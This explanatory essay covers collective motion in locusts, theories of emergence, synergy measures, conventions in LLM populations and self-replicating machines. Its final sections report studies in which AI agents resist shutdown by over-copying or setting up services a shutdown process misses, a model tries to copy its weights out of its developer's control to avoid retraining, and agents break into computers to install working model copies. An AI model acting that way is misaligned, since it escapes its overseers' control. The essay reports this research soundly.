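Young desert locusts cannot fly, but they march across the land in huge bands. They provided the first good test of whether animals' movement becomes ordered once they are crowded enough. For *From disorder to order in marching locusts* (2006), Buhl, Sumpter and colleagues put groups of 5 to 120 locusts in a ring-shaped arena and filmed each group for eight hours. The arena was 80 centimetres wide, according to BioEd Online's *when locusts swarm en masse*.

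*Locust Marching Orders*, a summary in the *Journal of Experimental Biology*, describes how the behaviour changed with density. When only 2 to 7 locusts were moving, they rarely aligned. Groups of 10 to 25 marched the same way around the ring most of the time, but occasionally the whole group suddenly reversed. With 30 or more, the locusts aligned almost immediately and never reversed. Simulations based on the physicists' models produced much the same results, which suggested that real locusts undergo the transition the models predicted.

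The experiment could not establish why crowded locusts aligned, because density and alignment tend to rise together in groups of real locusts. A locust might have marched with the rest because it had many neighbours, whose errors averaged out, or because its neighbours were already marching in the same direction.

### A real locust in a virtual band

*The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts* (Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues, *Science*, February 2025) separated the two explanations. Iain Couzin, the senior author, had also worked on the 2006 experiment.

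The team began in Kenya in 2020, during a major outbreak. They impaired one sense in each of several groups of locusts and put the insects back into marching bands. Locusts that could not smell or could not see polarised light still marched with the band. Completely blinded locusts set off in random directions, and repeated bumps from other locusts often failed to orient them.

In the laboratory, a real locust walked freely on a device that kept it in place while projectors surrounded it with a virtual band. This let the researchers change the band's density independently of its order, meaning how closely the virtual locusts' directions matched. They tested 64 combinations, with densities from 1 to 64 locusts per square metre and order from 0 to 1. In 421 trials of 20 minutes each, the real locust followed a few virtual locusts heading the same way but not a dense crowd moving at random.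 Its alignment with the band depended strongly on order, and density made no significant difference.

Sayin and colleagues also reanalysed the 2006 data and, after allowing for statistical effects of group size, again found no evidence that order depended on density. "Things we thought we saw weren't there," Couzin told Wright, in *Desert Locusts Follow Unexpected Motion Rules*.

These results do not rule out alignment, because a locust that copied the average heading of its neighbours would also do better if their headings agreed. The clearest test of alignment put the real locust midway between two parallel bands marching in the same direction, either 8 or 50 centimetres away on each side. Any attraction to the two bands would have cancelled out, so a locust that matched headings should have marched along with them. Instead, most of the 50 locusts tested headed for one band or the other,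 roughly at right angles to the march.

Many animals have a reflex that makes them turn with a moving scene, but this reflex cannot be what makes locusts join a band. Locusts reared alone turned with a field of moving dots slightly more strongly than locusts reared in a crowd. Yet when the researchers placed both groups in a virtual band, only the crowd-reared locusts marched with it.

### Pursuit instead of alignment

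The researchers propose that a locust responds to its neighbours' positions rather than copying their headings. Their model is a ring attractor, a network of neurons arranged in a ring in which each position represents a direction. A neighbour on the left excites the neurons that represent left. Neurons for similar directions excite each other and suppress those for very different directions, so activity settles into a single peak. The locust then walks in the direction that the peak represents.

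In the model, two neighbours in nearly the same direction produce one merged peak, and the locust heads between them. If they are farther apart, one peak suppresses the other, and the locust follows the neighbour that produced the remaining peak. The team tested this by having a real locust follow two virtual ones walking side by side. When they were close together, the real locust stayed between them, and beyond a certain separation it followed one of them, as the model predicted.

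Animals that pursue one another can end up aligned without following an alignment rule. A locust that keeps walking towards another that is moving north will soon be walking north itself. When a virtual band moved away just ahead of a real locust, the locust marched as it did in a full band. *Allocentric flocking* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) simulated animals with ring attractors, which are neural networks that represent direction, and found that they formed coherent moving groups with no alignment rule. This happened only if the networks represented directions relative to the outside world, as a compass does. No collective motion emerged when they used only left and right relative to the animal's own body.

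Nobody has yet found the neurons that locusts use to pursue their neighbours. The ring attractor model fits their behaviour, but another mechanism might fit equally well. The evidence for it is better than the evidence for alignment in locusts, because it correctly predicted what an individual would do in situations where the alternatives predicted something else.

Physicists disagree about how much this damages the Vicsek model. Alexandre Solon told Wright that nobody would expect it to describe a locust between two bands accurately, since it is meant to capture properties that many kinds of group share. That is a fair defence of the model as physics, but it means dropping the claim that locusts march together because they match headings. In a commentary on the new work, quoted by EurekAlert!, Camille Buhl, the lead author of the 2006 study, and co-author Stephen Simpson report the new work's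 conclusion that it is time to stop treating locusts as particles that follow fixed rules.

### Why a convincing simulation is weak evidence

A simulation that reproduces a group's movement shows that its rules can produce the pattern, but not that animals follow them, because different rules can produce the same pattern. Locusts that chased their neighbours and locusts that copied their neighbours' headings could both end up marching round a ring together, and an observer could not tell from a film of the group which they were doing.

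Tracking each animal does not fully reveal the rules it follows. Researchers commonly infer these rules by measuring how an animal turns in response to its neighbours' positions and headings. Salahshour (2026), in *Bearing, heading and the perceptual geometry of collective motion*, shows mathematically how this can mislead. Suppose a fish steers only towards its neighbour but reacts slightly late, so it aims at where the neighbour was a moment ago. Its turns then also depend on how the neighbour has moved in the meantime. Depending on how attraction changes with distance, the fish can appear to align with its neighbour's heading or to turn the opposite way, although it has no rule about headings.

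The locust result may not hold for other species. *Closed-loop real-virtual interactions validate 3D model of social coordination in fish* describes tracking studies that found separate alignment and attraction responses in fish. Salahshour cites others that found no explicit matching of body orientation in golden shiners and only weak evidence of a response to orientation in mosquitofish. His own analysis of schooling fish gave different results depending on how he measured turning, so it is still unclear whether fish align. The question also remains open for birds, because the starling studies measured how many neighbours a bird interacts with and how far changes extend, and both findings are compatible with more than one rule.

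### Moving together and choosing well

An animal group can coordinate its movement without solving a problem. When honeybees choose a nest, the quality of the sites affects the outcome, but nothing in Vicsek's model corresponds to quality. Every direction is as good as any other, so a group heading for a cliff could have an order parameter of 1, which means perfect alignment. Reynolds described what his boids did by themselves as "happy aimless flocking", and he had to give them a target when he wanted them to go somewhere.

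Locusts marching in a ring are an intermediate case, because they reach agreement, as the bees do, but neither direction is better. *Consensus Formation and Change are Enhanced by Neutrality* treats clockwise and anticlockwise as two options and the march as a consensus on one of them. It reports that many of the locusts stop for a period while the group reverses.

Flocking can let birds escape a danger that most of them never detected. If a falcon attacks from one side, the birds that see it turn away, and the turn spreads to the others without the flock comparing possible escape routes. A turn that began with a false alarm could spread in the same way.

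## What makes group behaviour emergent

Biologists call the ants' choice of a short path and the flock's escape turn emergent behaviour, because both arise from the members' interactions and no member shows them alone. Bedau (1997) writes in *Weak Emergence* that people expect an emergent phenomenon to be produced by underlying processes and also to be somehow independent of them. Philosophers have found the idea puzzling because these two expectations together can sound like getting something from nothing.

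### Weak and strong emergence

Bedau calls a state of a whole system weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rules governing the parts and their starting conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step. The balance of a savings account after 30 years at fixed interest is not weakly emergent, because a formula gives it without calculating the balance for each year in between.

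His main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. Some patterns are easy to work out. A square of four living cells never changes, and a "glider" of five cells moves diagonally across the grid, although no individual cell moves. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and throws off gliders. The only known way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps.

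Bedau thinks even a being with unlimited calculating power would have to run the simulation, though it would finish sooner, so he does not attribute the need to run it to human limitations.

Strong emergence is a much bolder idea. *Strong and weak emergence* (Chalmers, 2006) defines a phenomenon as strongly emergent if it arises from a lower level but truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about that level. If a colony's behaviour were strongly emergent, even someone who knew everything about every ant and how the ants interact could not work out what the colony would do. Defenders have offered consciousness and embryo development as examples. Bedau accepts that strong emergence is logically possible but calls it "uncomfortably like magic", and he found no active research that depended on it.

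The physicist Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972) is a classic defence of emergence, but it doesn't require strong emergence. Anderson accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all matter, but argued that knowing those laws isn't enough to work out how large collections of particles behave, so chemistry and biology need their own concepts.

Weak emergence is enough to explain swarm behaviour, because the group's patterns can be deduced from the rules its members follow. Simulated ants and flocks, for example, produce their patterns from local rules alone. This is even clearer for a group of AI agents, which is itself a computation. Anyone with the models' weights, all the inputs and the random numbers used could in principle replay everything the group did.

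Weak emergence is also enough to justify concern about collective danger. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list among their concerns agent populations that acquire "collective capabilities that no individual agent possesses". Tests of single agents could miss such a capability even if it were only weakly emergent.

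Definitions written for AI policy are sometimes unclear about which kind of emergence they cover. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of the whole system that nobody can deduce or explain from the behaviour of its single components. This describes most swarms if the components are considered one at a time. If their interactions are also included, the definition describes strong emergence, and no simulation could warn of the risks.

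Bedau's definition of weak emergence is narrower than ordinary scientific usage. A few lines of algebra show when honeybees' stop signals will break a tie between two nest sites. Because no simulation is needed, the tie-breaking is not weakly emergent under Bedau's definition, though biologists would still call it emergent. The broader meaning is more useful for swarms. It counts a group behaviour as emergent if it arises from interactions and no member shows it alone.

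### Addition, surprise and design

Some group properties are just sums. A heap of sand, for example, weighs as much as its grains do separately. The heap's slope, which no single grain has, is emergent. It forms as grains of dry sand slide down until friction with their neighbours holds them, usually at between 30 and 35 degrees. One heap can therefore have both additive and emergent properties, so it makes little sense to ask whether the heap itself is emergent.

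If bad news makes every trader decide independently to sell, the resulting market crash is the sum of their decisions. But traders also react to each other, so a crash can be larger than the sum of their responses to the news. Suppose that the first of ten traders will sell once the price has fallen by 1 point, the second once it has fallen by 2, and so on up to 10, and that each sale lowers the price by another point. If bad news lowers the price by 1 point, only the first trader sells in response to the news itself, but that sale brings the fall to 2 points, so the second trader sells, and so on until all ten have sold. If the third trader had waited for a fall of 4 points, the selling would have stopped after two sales.

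Surprise is a poor test of emergence. A biologist who has read about the bridge experiments expects the colony to settle on the shorter branch, but the result is still emergent because the ants' interactions produce it. Some definitions do rely on surprise. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if truths about it are unexpected given the principles of the lower level, so his "weak emergence" differs from Bedau's.

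AI researchers often use "emergent" in a similar way, for an ability that appears unexpectedly in larger models. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that such jumps can be artefacts of how researchers score the models. For example, suppose a model's chance of getting each digit of a sum right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90% as the model gets larger. Its chance of getting all ten digits right then rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, which looks like a sudden new ability. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, showed that claims about emergent abilities are also distorted when developers use knowledge about the test tasks during training.

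An orchestra shows why interaction isn't sufficient either. The players listen and adjust to each other, and none of them could play the symphony alone. But their coordination is designed, because the composer wrote each instrument's part and the conductor sets the tempo. If the audience's applause afterwards falls into a steady rhythm, that rhythm is emergent, because each person is only adjusting to the clapping nearby.

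| Example | Do interactions produce it? | Could an expert predict it? | Did someone plan it? | Emergent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a heap of sand | No | Yes | No | No |
| Slope of the heap | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ants settling on the shorter branch | Yes | Usually | No | Yes |
| Orchestra playing a symphony | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Crash in which traders react to each other | Yes | Rarely | No | Yes |

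### Measuring what the parts say only together

Riedl and Rosas want claims of emergence to rest on measurement. They use information theory, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose that two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry information about an outcome Y. Some of it may be unique to one source, and some may be redundant, meaning that either source provides it. The rest is synergy, information that the sources carry jointly and that neither carries separately. The total is

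I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy

and what X₁ tells by itself, I(X₁; Y), is the redundancy plus the part unique to X₁. The same goes for X₂.

The standard example of pure synergy is the exclusive-or of two bits set by fair coin tosses. The output is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

| First bit | Second bit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
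| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the first bit is 0, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true if the first bit is 1. The first bit alone therefore carries 0 bits of information about the output, as does the second. Together they determine the output completely, which is 1 bit of information. Since neither bit alone carries any information about the output, the redundant part and both unique parts must be zero, and the synergy is 1 bit.

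If the second bit is always a copy of the first and the output repeats them, either bit is enough to know the output, so all the information about it is redundant and there is no synergy. Riedl and Rosas conclude that perfectly synchronised clones cannot have synergy, and that members have to differ in some way, if only in their circumstances. Redundancy has an advantage, because the information survives the loss of one source, whereas in the exclusive-or, losing either bit makes the other useless.

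Most cases are less clear-cut. If the output is 1 only when both input bits are 1, each bit alone carries 0.31 bits of information about it and the two together carry 0.81. These three known quantities are not enough to determine the four unknown ones, so the synergy depends on how one defines redundancy. A common choice is the smaller of the amounts that each bit carries alone, which gives a synergy of 0.5 bits. With no redundancy, the synergy would be 0.19 bits. The calculation also becomes unmanageable with six or more sources, so researchers studying larger groups usually look at pairs or triplets.

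### A shared convention among language models

Two experiments looked for emergent behaviour in groups of language models. The first, reported in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), used populations of 24 agents, all running the same model. The researchers repeatedly paired two agents at random and had each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters, but its instructions mentioned only one other player, not a wider population.

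All the agents in a population ended up using the same letter. This happened by round 15 with three of the four models and took longer with Llama 2, the oldest. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The researchers then cut the list to two letters, Q and M. An agent with no history had no clear preference. Llama 3.1, for example, chose M 5,079 times out of 10,000. Yet all 40 populations of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M.

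The bias came from how agents responded to their histories. After one encounter, they treated both letters alike, nearly always repeating a letter that had matched and switching if it had not. After two failures, they favoured M. An agent that had played M and then Q, while its partners played Q and then M, chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Overall, agents picked M about 56% of the time in their third encounter. That made M more likely to match, and each match made agents more likely to play it again, the same positive feedback as in the ant trail.

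Single agents do have some bias, which a tester could have found by giving one agent every possible two-round history. But to predict the population's choice, the tester would also need to know how often each history occurs in a population. When Flint Ashery and colleagues looked at Llama 3.1's responses early in the game, with all histories equally common, the responses slightly favoured Q, whereas the population settled on M. Predicting M meant running the game forward, which is close to what Bedau means by weak emergence.

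In a further test, every agent began with a history of agreeing on one letter. The researchers then added committed agents that always played the other letter, and looked for the smallest number needed to convert the rest.

| Model | Populations out of 40 that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
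| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The required share of committed agents ranged from 2% to 67%, so it was not always a minority. Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. The figures for Llama 3 are less certain and not fully comparable, because they come from three runs with larger populations and shorter memories. The group bias is also doubtful for Claude on this pair of letters, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

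Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspected that the models were reproducing what they had learned from published research. They showed the rules to 14 models. Most recognised a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best strategy, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation makes agreement trivial, because its agents keep the last word that matched.

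In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who ran the original study, asked models whether they were playing against one player or a population. The models always answered one player. Advice that works for two players can prevent agreement in a population, because different pairs would settle on different letters. A memorised script also could not easily explain why a few committed agents overturned an established choice.

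The reply is convincing about the group bias and the tipping points, but Barrie and Törnberg may still be right that the habit of repeating a successful choice came from training data. That would weaken any comparison with how people form conventions, but it would not make the group's behaviour less emergent. Ants' choice of branch is emergent even though they inherit their response to scent.

### Ten agents guessing one number

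Riedl (2025) measured synergy directly in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. In groups of ten, agents running GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see each other's guesses and did not know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

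Agents that all reason identically do badly when their guesses must add up to a target. If the target is 163, ten identical whole-number guesses can total 160 or 170 but never 163, so the group swings back and forth. To reach 163, some agents must guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules. The second also assigned each agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music, and the third added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

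He first tested for synergy by checking whether the group's current error predicted its next error better than the agents' separate guesses did when their contributions were added up. Only 3.5% of groups passed individually at the usual 5% threshold, fewer than expected by chance, although a test that pooled all the groups was highly significant. He then checked whether pairs of agents jointly carried information about their own next guesses that neither agent carried alone, and about 32% of groups passed.

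The agents' roles depended more clearly on the prompt. Consistent differences between agents, such as some always guessing high, were more common with personas and most common when agents also had to think about the others. The guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error only in this last condition. But these guesses predicted it no better than those of the best pair among the three, so Riedl found no sign of more complex coordination. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better.

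Riedl's evidence for synergy is weaker than the evidence for group bias in the letter game. When he sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and subtracted what uncoordinated agents would have done, only the groups told to think about the others showed synergy. With a simpler correction, every group except those showed it. He acknowledges that a single task is not enough to resolve the question.

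The most elaborate prompt also told agents to consider what roles others might be playing and to complement them. This coordination was partly designed, although the prompt didn't specify how agents should complement each other. The agents also received a central signal. Under Flint Ashery and colleagues' strict definition, coordination is emergent only if it comes from purely local incentives, but they accept that researchers commonly relax this requirement for groups that receive reports on their collective state.

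A group can have synergy without outperforming an individual, and Riedl did not set out to show that groups perform better. A single agent that could name the total itself would find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time.

### More than a name for surprise

Sceptics suspect that "emergent" only describes what somebody failed to predict. The philosopher Jessica Wilson raised a related objection to Bedau's definition in 2013, according to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*. If a state is emergent because nobody can derive it without simulation, the definition seems to describe our knowledge rather than the world.

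Bedau answers that a shortcut either exists or does not, whether or not anyone has looked for it. This answer is good in principle but often hard to apply, because showing that no shortcut exists is much harder than failing to find one. Even his claim about the R pentomino depends on current knowledge.

Measuring a group property avoids this difficulty because the result does not depend on what observers expect. The exclusive-or has a synergy of 1 bit even for an engineer who uses it every day. Llama 3.1 populations settled on M in all 40 runs, and that result would stand even if everyone had expected it. Riedl and Rosas therefore propose a test that a claim of emergence can fail. The system must carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters to its task.

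The result still depends on what the researcher counts as a part, which outcome they study, how far ahead they look and how they define redundancy. Riedl's results changed with some of these choices. But two researchers who make the same choices and use the same data will get the same number, whatever they expected.

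## Machines, programs and AI agents that copy themselves

A group whose members copy themselves can grow without anyone adding to it. Worker ants do not make more worker ants, and researchers started every language model in the letter game. A mathematician worked out in the 1940s how a machine could copy itself, but physical machines still depend on people for their parts. Software has come much further. In 2026, AI agents broke into test computers and installed working copies of themselves, and some of those copies did the same.

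How advanced a self-copying system is depends on whether its copies can make further copies, as self-replication requires, and on what its surroundings must supply, such as parts, energy or computers. These needs determine where copies can spread and what would stop them.

### Von Neumann's design

John von Neumann asked how a machine would have to be organised to reproduce itself. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) describes von Neumann's first version, in which a machine floats on an endless lake covered with loose parts. The parts drift about at random and include girders, switches, delay units, sensors, and devices that move, cut or join other parts. The machine carries a tape, made of girders joined in a zigzag, that describes what to build. An extra girder sticking out at a joint stands for 1, and its absence stands for 0. When a part it needs drifts past, the machine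 picks it up and puts it in place.

A complete description of the machine would seem to have to include the tape. But then the tape would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this, as *From Idea to Reality* explains, by using the tape in two ways. The machine follows it as instructions and also copies it without interpreting it. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, list the four parts this requires:

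- a constructor, which reads a description and builds whatever it describes
- a copier, which duplicates the description
- a controller, which switches the constructor and the copier on and off
- a description of the constructor, copier and controller, but not of itself

The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the description. It then starts the constructor, which follows the description and builds a second constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the machine attaches the duplicate description to them. If A, B and C are the constructor, copier and controller, and f(A + B + C) is their description, then

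(A + B + C) + f(A + B + C) produces another (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C)

The new machine has everything the old one had, so it can copy itself too.

If somebody adds the description of a lamp to the tape, the machine builds an offspring with a lamp. The offspring's tape also describes the lamp, so all later generations have one. Changes to the description are therefore heritable, and such machines could in principle evolve. Living cells turned out to use information in the same two ways. Ribosomes read genetic information to build proteins, while enzymes copy the DNA without interpreting it.

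The mechanics of floating parts complicated the problem without clarifying its logic, so von Neumann moved his machine to a grid, much like that of Conway's later Game of Life. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. Von Neumann died in 1957 before finishing the work, and Burks completed it. Pesavento describes a computer implementation in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*.

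Von Neumann's constructor can build any machine that can be made from its kinds of parts, which is much more than copying requires. McMullin, a later researcher quoted by Freitas and Merkle, called this generality "absurdly overkill" for replication alone.

Von Neumann's machine also depends heavily on its surroundings, since the lake provides finished switches and sensors in unlimited numbers. Living things depend on their surroundings too. The computer scientist Nick Szabo points out that bacteria rely on a food web of other organisms, and suggests that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the slow-growing lichen. A virus has to use a cell's entire copying machinery. Something that depends on its surroundings can therefore still count as a replicator, but the dependence limits where it can spread, so von Neumann's machine would be harmless anywhere without a supply of loose switches.

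### Drexler's arithmetic and grey goo

K. Eric Drexler, the engineer behind the grey goo scenario, estimated in *Engines of Creation* (1986) how fast a microscopic replicator could multiply (passage reproduced by Freitas and Merkle). He assumed a machine of one billion atoms that could place a million atoms per second. It would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, about as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions.

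Ten hours are 36,000 seconds, enough time for 36 rounds of copying. If only the original machine made copies, there would be 36 of them. But if every copy also makes copies, the number doubles in each round, so after ten hours there are

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

or about 69 billion machines. If they consisted of carbon, they would weigh only about 1.4 milligrams altogether. After another nine hours of doubling they would weigh about 6 tonnes, and about 20 hours after that, more than the Earth.

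The calculation assumes that the machines never run out of material. Drexler's replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals, and a related design in Freitas and Merkle's book needs a special chemical bath. Such machines would stop when the chemicals ran out. To produce grey goo, a replicator would have to use whatever it found outdoors, and such a machine would be much harder to design.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), Robert Freitas calculated how fast such replicators could consume the biosphere. Taking living matter apart and rebuilding it gives off heat, so faster replicators heat their surroundings more. Freitas found that replicators slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would be easier to detect from their heat. This is a good argument against grey goo taking over in days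 without anyone noticing. It does not show that grey goo is impossible, and early detection would help only if people had a way to destroy the replicators.

Drexler later argued that nobody needs free-living replicators. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix proposed factories whose tiny machines stay fixed in place and cannot use natural resources such as plants. Such a factory could still make parts for another factory. The Foresight Institute describes a desktop version that could build a laptop with a billion processors. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody might still build a dangerous replicator on purpose, but they thought it would be very difficult and that few people would have a reason to try.

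Nobody has built either kind of machine. Szabo doubts that the smallest replicators are possible. He argues that once a designer has to work out how the machine would place each atom, there may be no way to arrange, say, ten million carbon atoms so that they can copy themselves.

### Frog cells and robots that grow

*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest anyone has come to von Neumann's lake. The team used xenobots, which are clumps of cells from frog embryos that swim by beating tiny hairs, and put them in a dish with thousands of loose cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed loose cells into piles, and piles that were large enough developed into new xenobots over several days. The new xenobots could then make piles of their own.

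The process soon died out. Round xenobots produced two generations at most. A computer search for better shapes found a C shape, which sweeps up cells more effectively, and xenobots that the researchers carved into this shape produced up to four. The xenobots assemble copies but do not make the cells, so people had to take cells from frog embryos and supply a fresh batch for each generation. The xenobots also have nothing like von Neumann's tape to pass the C shape on to their offspring.

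Robots have made less progress. In *Robot metabolism*, Wyder and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University built robots from bars that can lengthen, shorten and attach to each other with magnets. The robots can pick up more bars and add them to their own bodies. One pyramid-shaped robot added a bar, used it like a walking stick and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. This growth could be a step towards self-replication, but the robots in the experiment could not make more bars. People make the bars, including the motors, batteries and electronics inside them.

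### What a copy of an AI agent consists of

Software can copy itself without making physical parts. Copying a file takes almost no material or energy, and the computer that runs the copy supplies everything else. Self-copying programs can also arise without a designer. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) cites work in which they arose from random instructions. In its own experiments, such programs also developed ways to cooperate, although they had to earn the energy they used.

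A working copy of an AI agent needs the model's weights, the software that runs the model, a harness (the program that connects the model to its tools), instructions and a suitable computer. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B, a model that anyone can download, take up about 119 gigabytes, and the model runs on two expensive graphics processors (GPUs). Most computers that a worm could infect could not run this model.

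A language model normally has no access to its own weights, but an agent that can use the computer's file system may be able to copy them. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, looked for a way for a model to reproduce without copying its weights and arrived at a design close to von Neumann's. He trained a very small model to output a text of 1,791 characters. When a computer runs this text as a program, it trains a new model to output the same text. The text is therefore both a set of instructions and something to copy.

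Hintze followed this model for three generations and had each generation produce 20 texts. The generations yielded 14, 15 and 14 exact copies respectively, and the copies also worked. When he asked nine leading AI models to write such a text, five succeeded. The surrounding setup still had to run the program, prompt each new model and record its output.

Hintze's tiny models could only reproduce, so he tried the method on Qwen3-0.6B, a small but real language model, by training a new model on its output. After about two days on a powerful GPU, the new model usually reproduced the text well enough for the text to work. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, however, it kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Training a copy of a much larger model this way would cost far more, so for now a capable model can realistically spread only if something copies its weights.

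### Early tests

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which split self-replication into separate tasks in four areas: obtaining computing resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them on another computer and keeping the copy running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 types of task, according to the summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

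RepliBench did not test whether an agent could complete all the steps in a row, which is much harder than completing each one separately. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each of four steps, and the chances are independent, it will complete all four only about 6% of the time.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested the whole process by telling 32 AI systems to copy themselves, with ten attempts each and no human help. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and one of these, running a model with 32 billion parameters, succeeded in 70% of its attempts. But the systems did not have to find or break into another computer, because the researchers had given them access to the copy's destination.

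### Copies that nobody requested

An agent that can copy itself when told to may never do so otherwise. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models without mentioning copying in the instructions. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster of computers and had the tools to start more copies of itself. In one task, user requests overloaded the service, and the agent had to return the load to a healthy level. Starting some copies was a sensible way to do this, so the researchers counted how often an agent started more than it needed.

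Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72B both completed the task in all ten trials. Claude started two copies each time, which was enough, while Qwen started too many every time, 66 in total. The two models would have scored the same on a test that measured only whether an agent could copy itself.

In a second task, the agent had to keep the service available while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it. This reversed the ranking, with Claude Sonnet 4 starting too many copies in 90% of trials and Qwen-2.5-72B in none. In 40% of trials, Claude also set up a separate service that the shutdown process did not affect. Overall, Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models had a marked tendency towards uncontrolled copying.

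The word "uncontrolled" makes this sound more alarming than it is. The agents used tools they had permission to use, on computers the researchers had provided, and their instructions were to take "appropriate measures" to keep the service running. An overcautious engineer might also have started too many copies. Agents that used the companies' own models, such as Claude, copied only the program that contacted the model, because the model itself ran elsewhere. The best-supported finding is that an agent's restraint in one situation is a poor predictor of what it will do in another.

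Zhang and colleagues also concluded that models copy themselves less recklessly if they reason step by step before acting. The overload task supports this. Qwen3-32B started too many copies in 80% of trials with reasoning and 100% without it. The results under threat of shutdown are unclear. Zhang and colleagues report 70% with reasoning and 40% without, but *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, reverses these figures.

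Air and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out of its developer's control in 35% to 80% of trials. The researchers had first trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In a comparison condition, the rate was 0.5%. The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, although the success rate of models it instructed to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

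### Agents that break into another computer

Air and colleagues removed one of the main limits of the earlier tests by requiring their agents to break into a second computer before installing a copy there. They gave each agent the computer's address and told it to do this. They counted a run as a success only if the newly installed model answered questions.

| Agent's model | Model it installed | Runs | Refusals | Successes | Success rate without refusals |
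|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

AI models improved strikingly within a year, and much of the improvement was in installing the copy. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the other computer in every run but rarely got a model working there.

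Only the Qwen agents replicated themselves. The Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen3.5-122B instead, because the weights of their own models stay on the companies' servers. Claude Opus 4.6 has a success rate of 81%, but the Qwen agent it installs has a success rate of only 19%. A population that started with one Claude agent would therefore soon consist mostly of Qwen agents.

Copies of Qwen3.5-122B could make further copies. When Air and colleagues started new runs from these copies, the success rate, excluding refusals, was 9% in the second round and 6% in the third. The copies had the same weights as the original, and each round used different target computers, so the lower rates do not show that copying made the agents worse.

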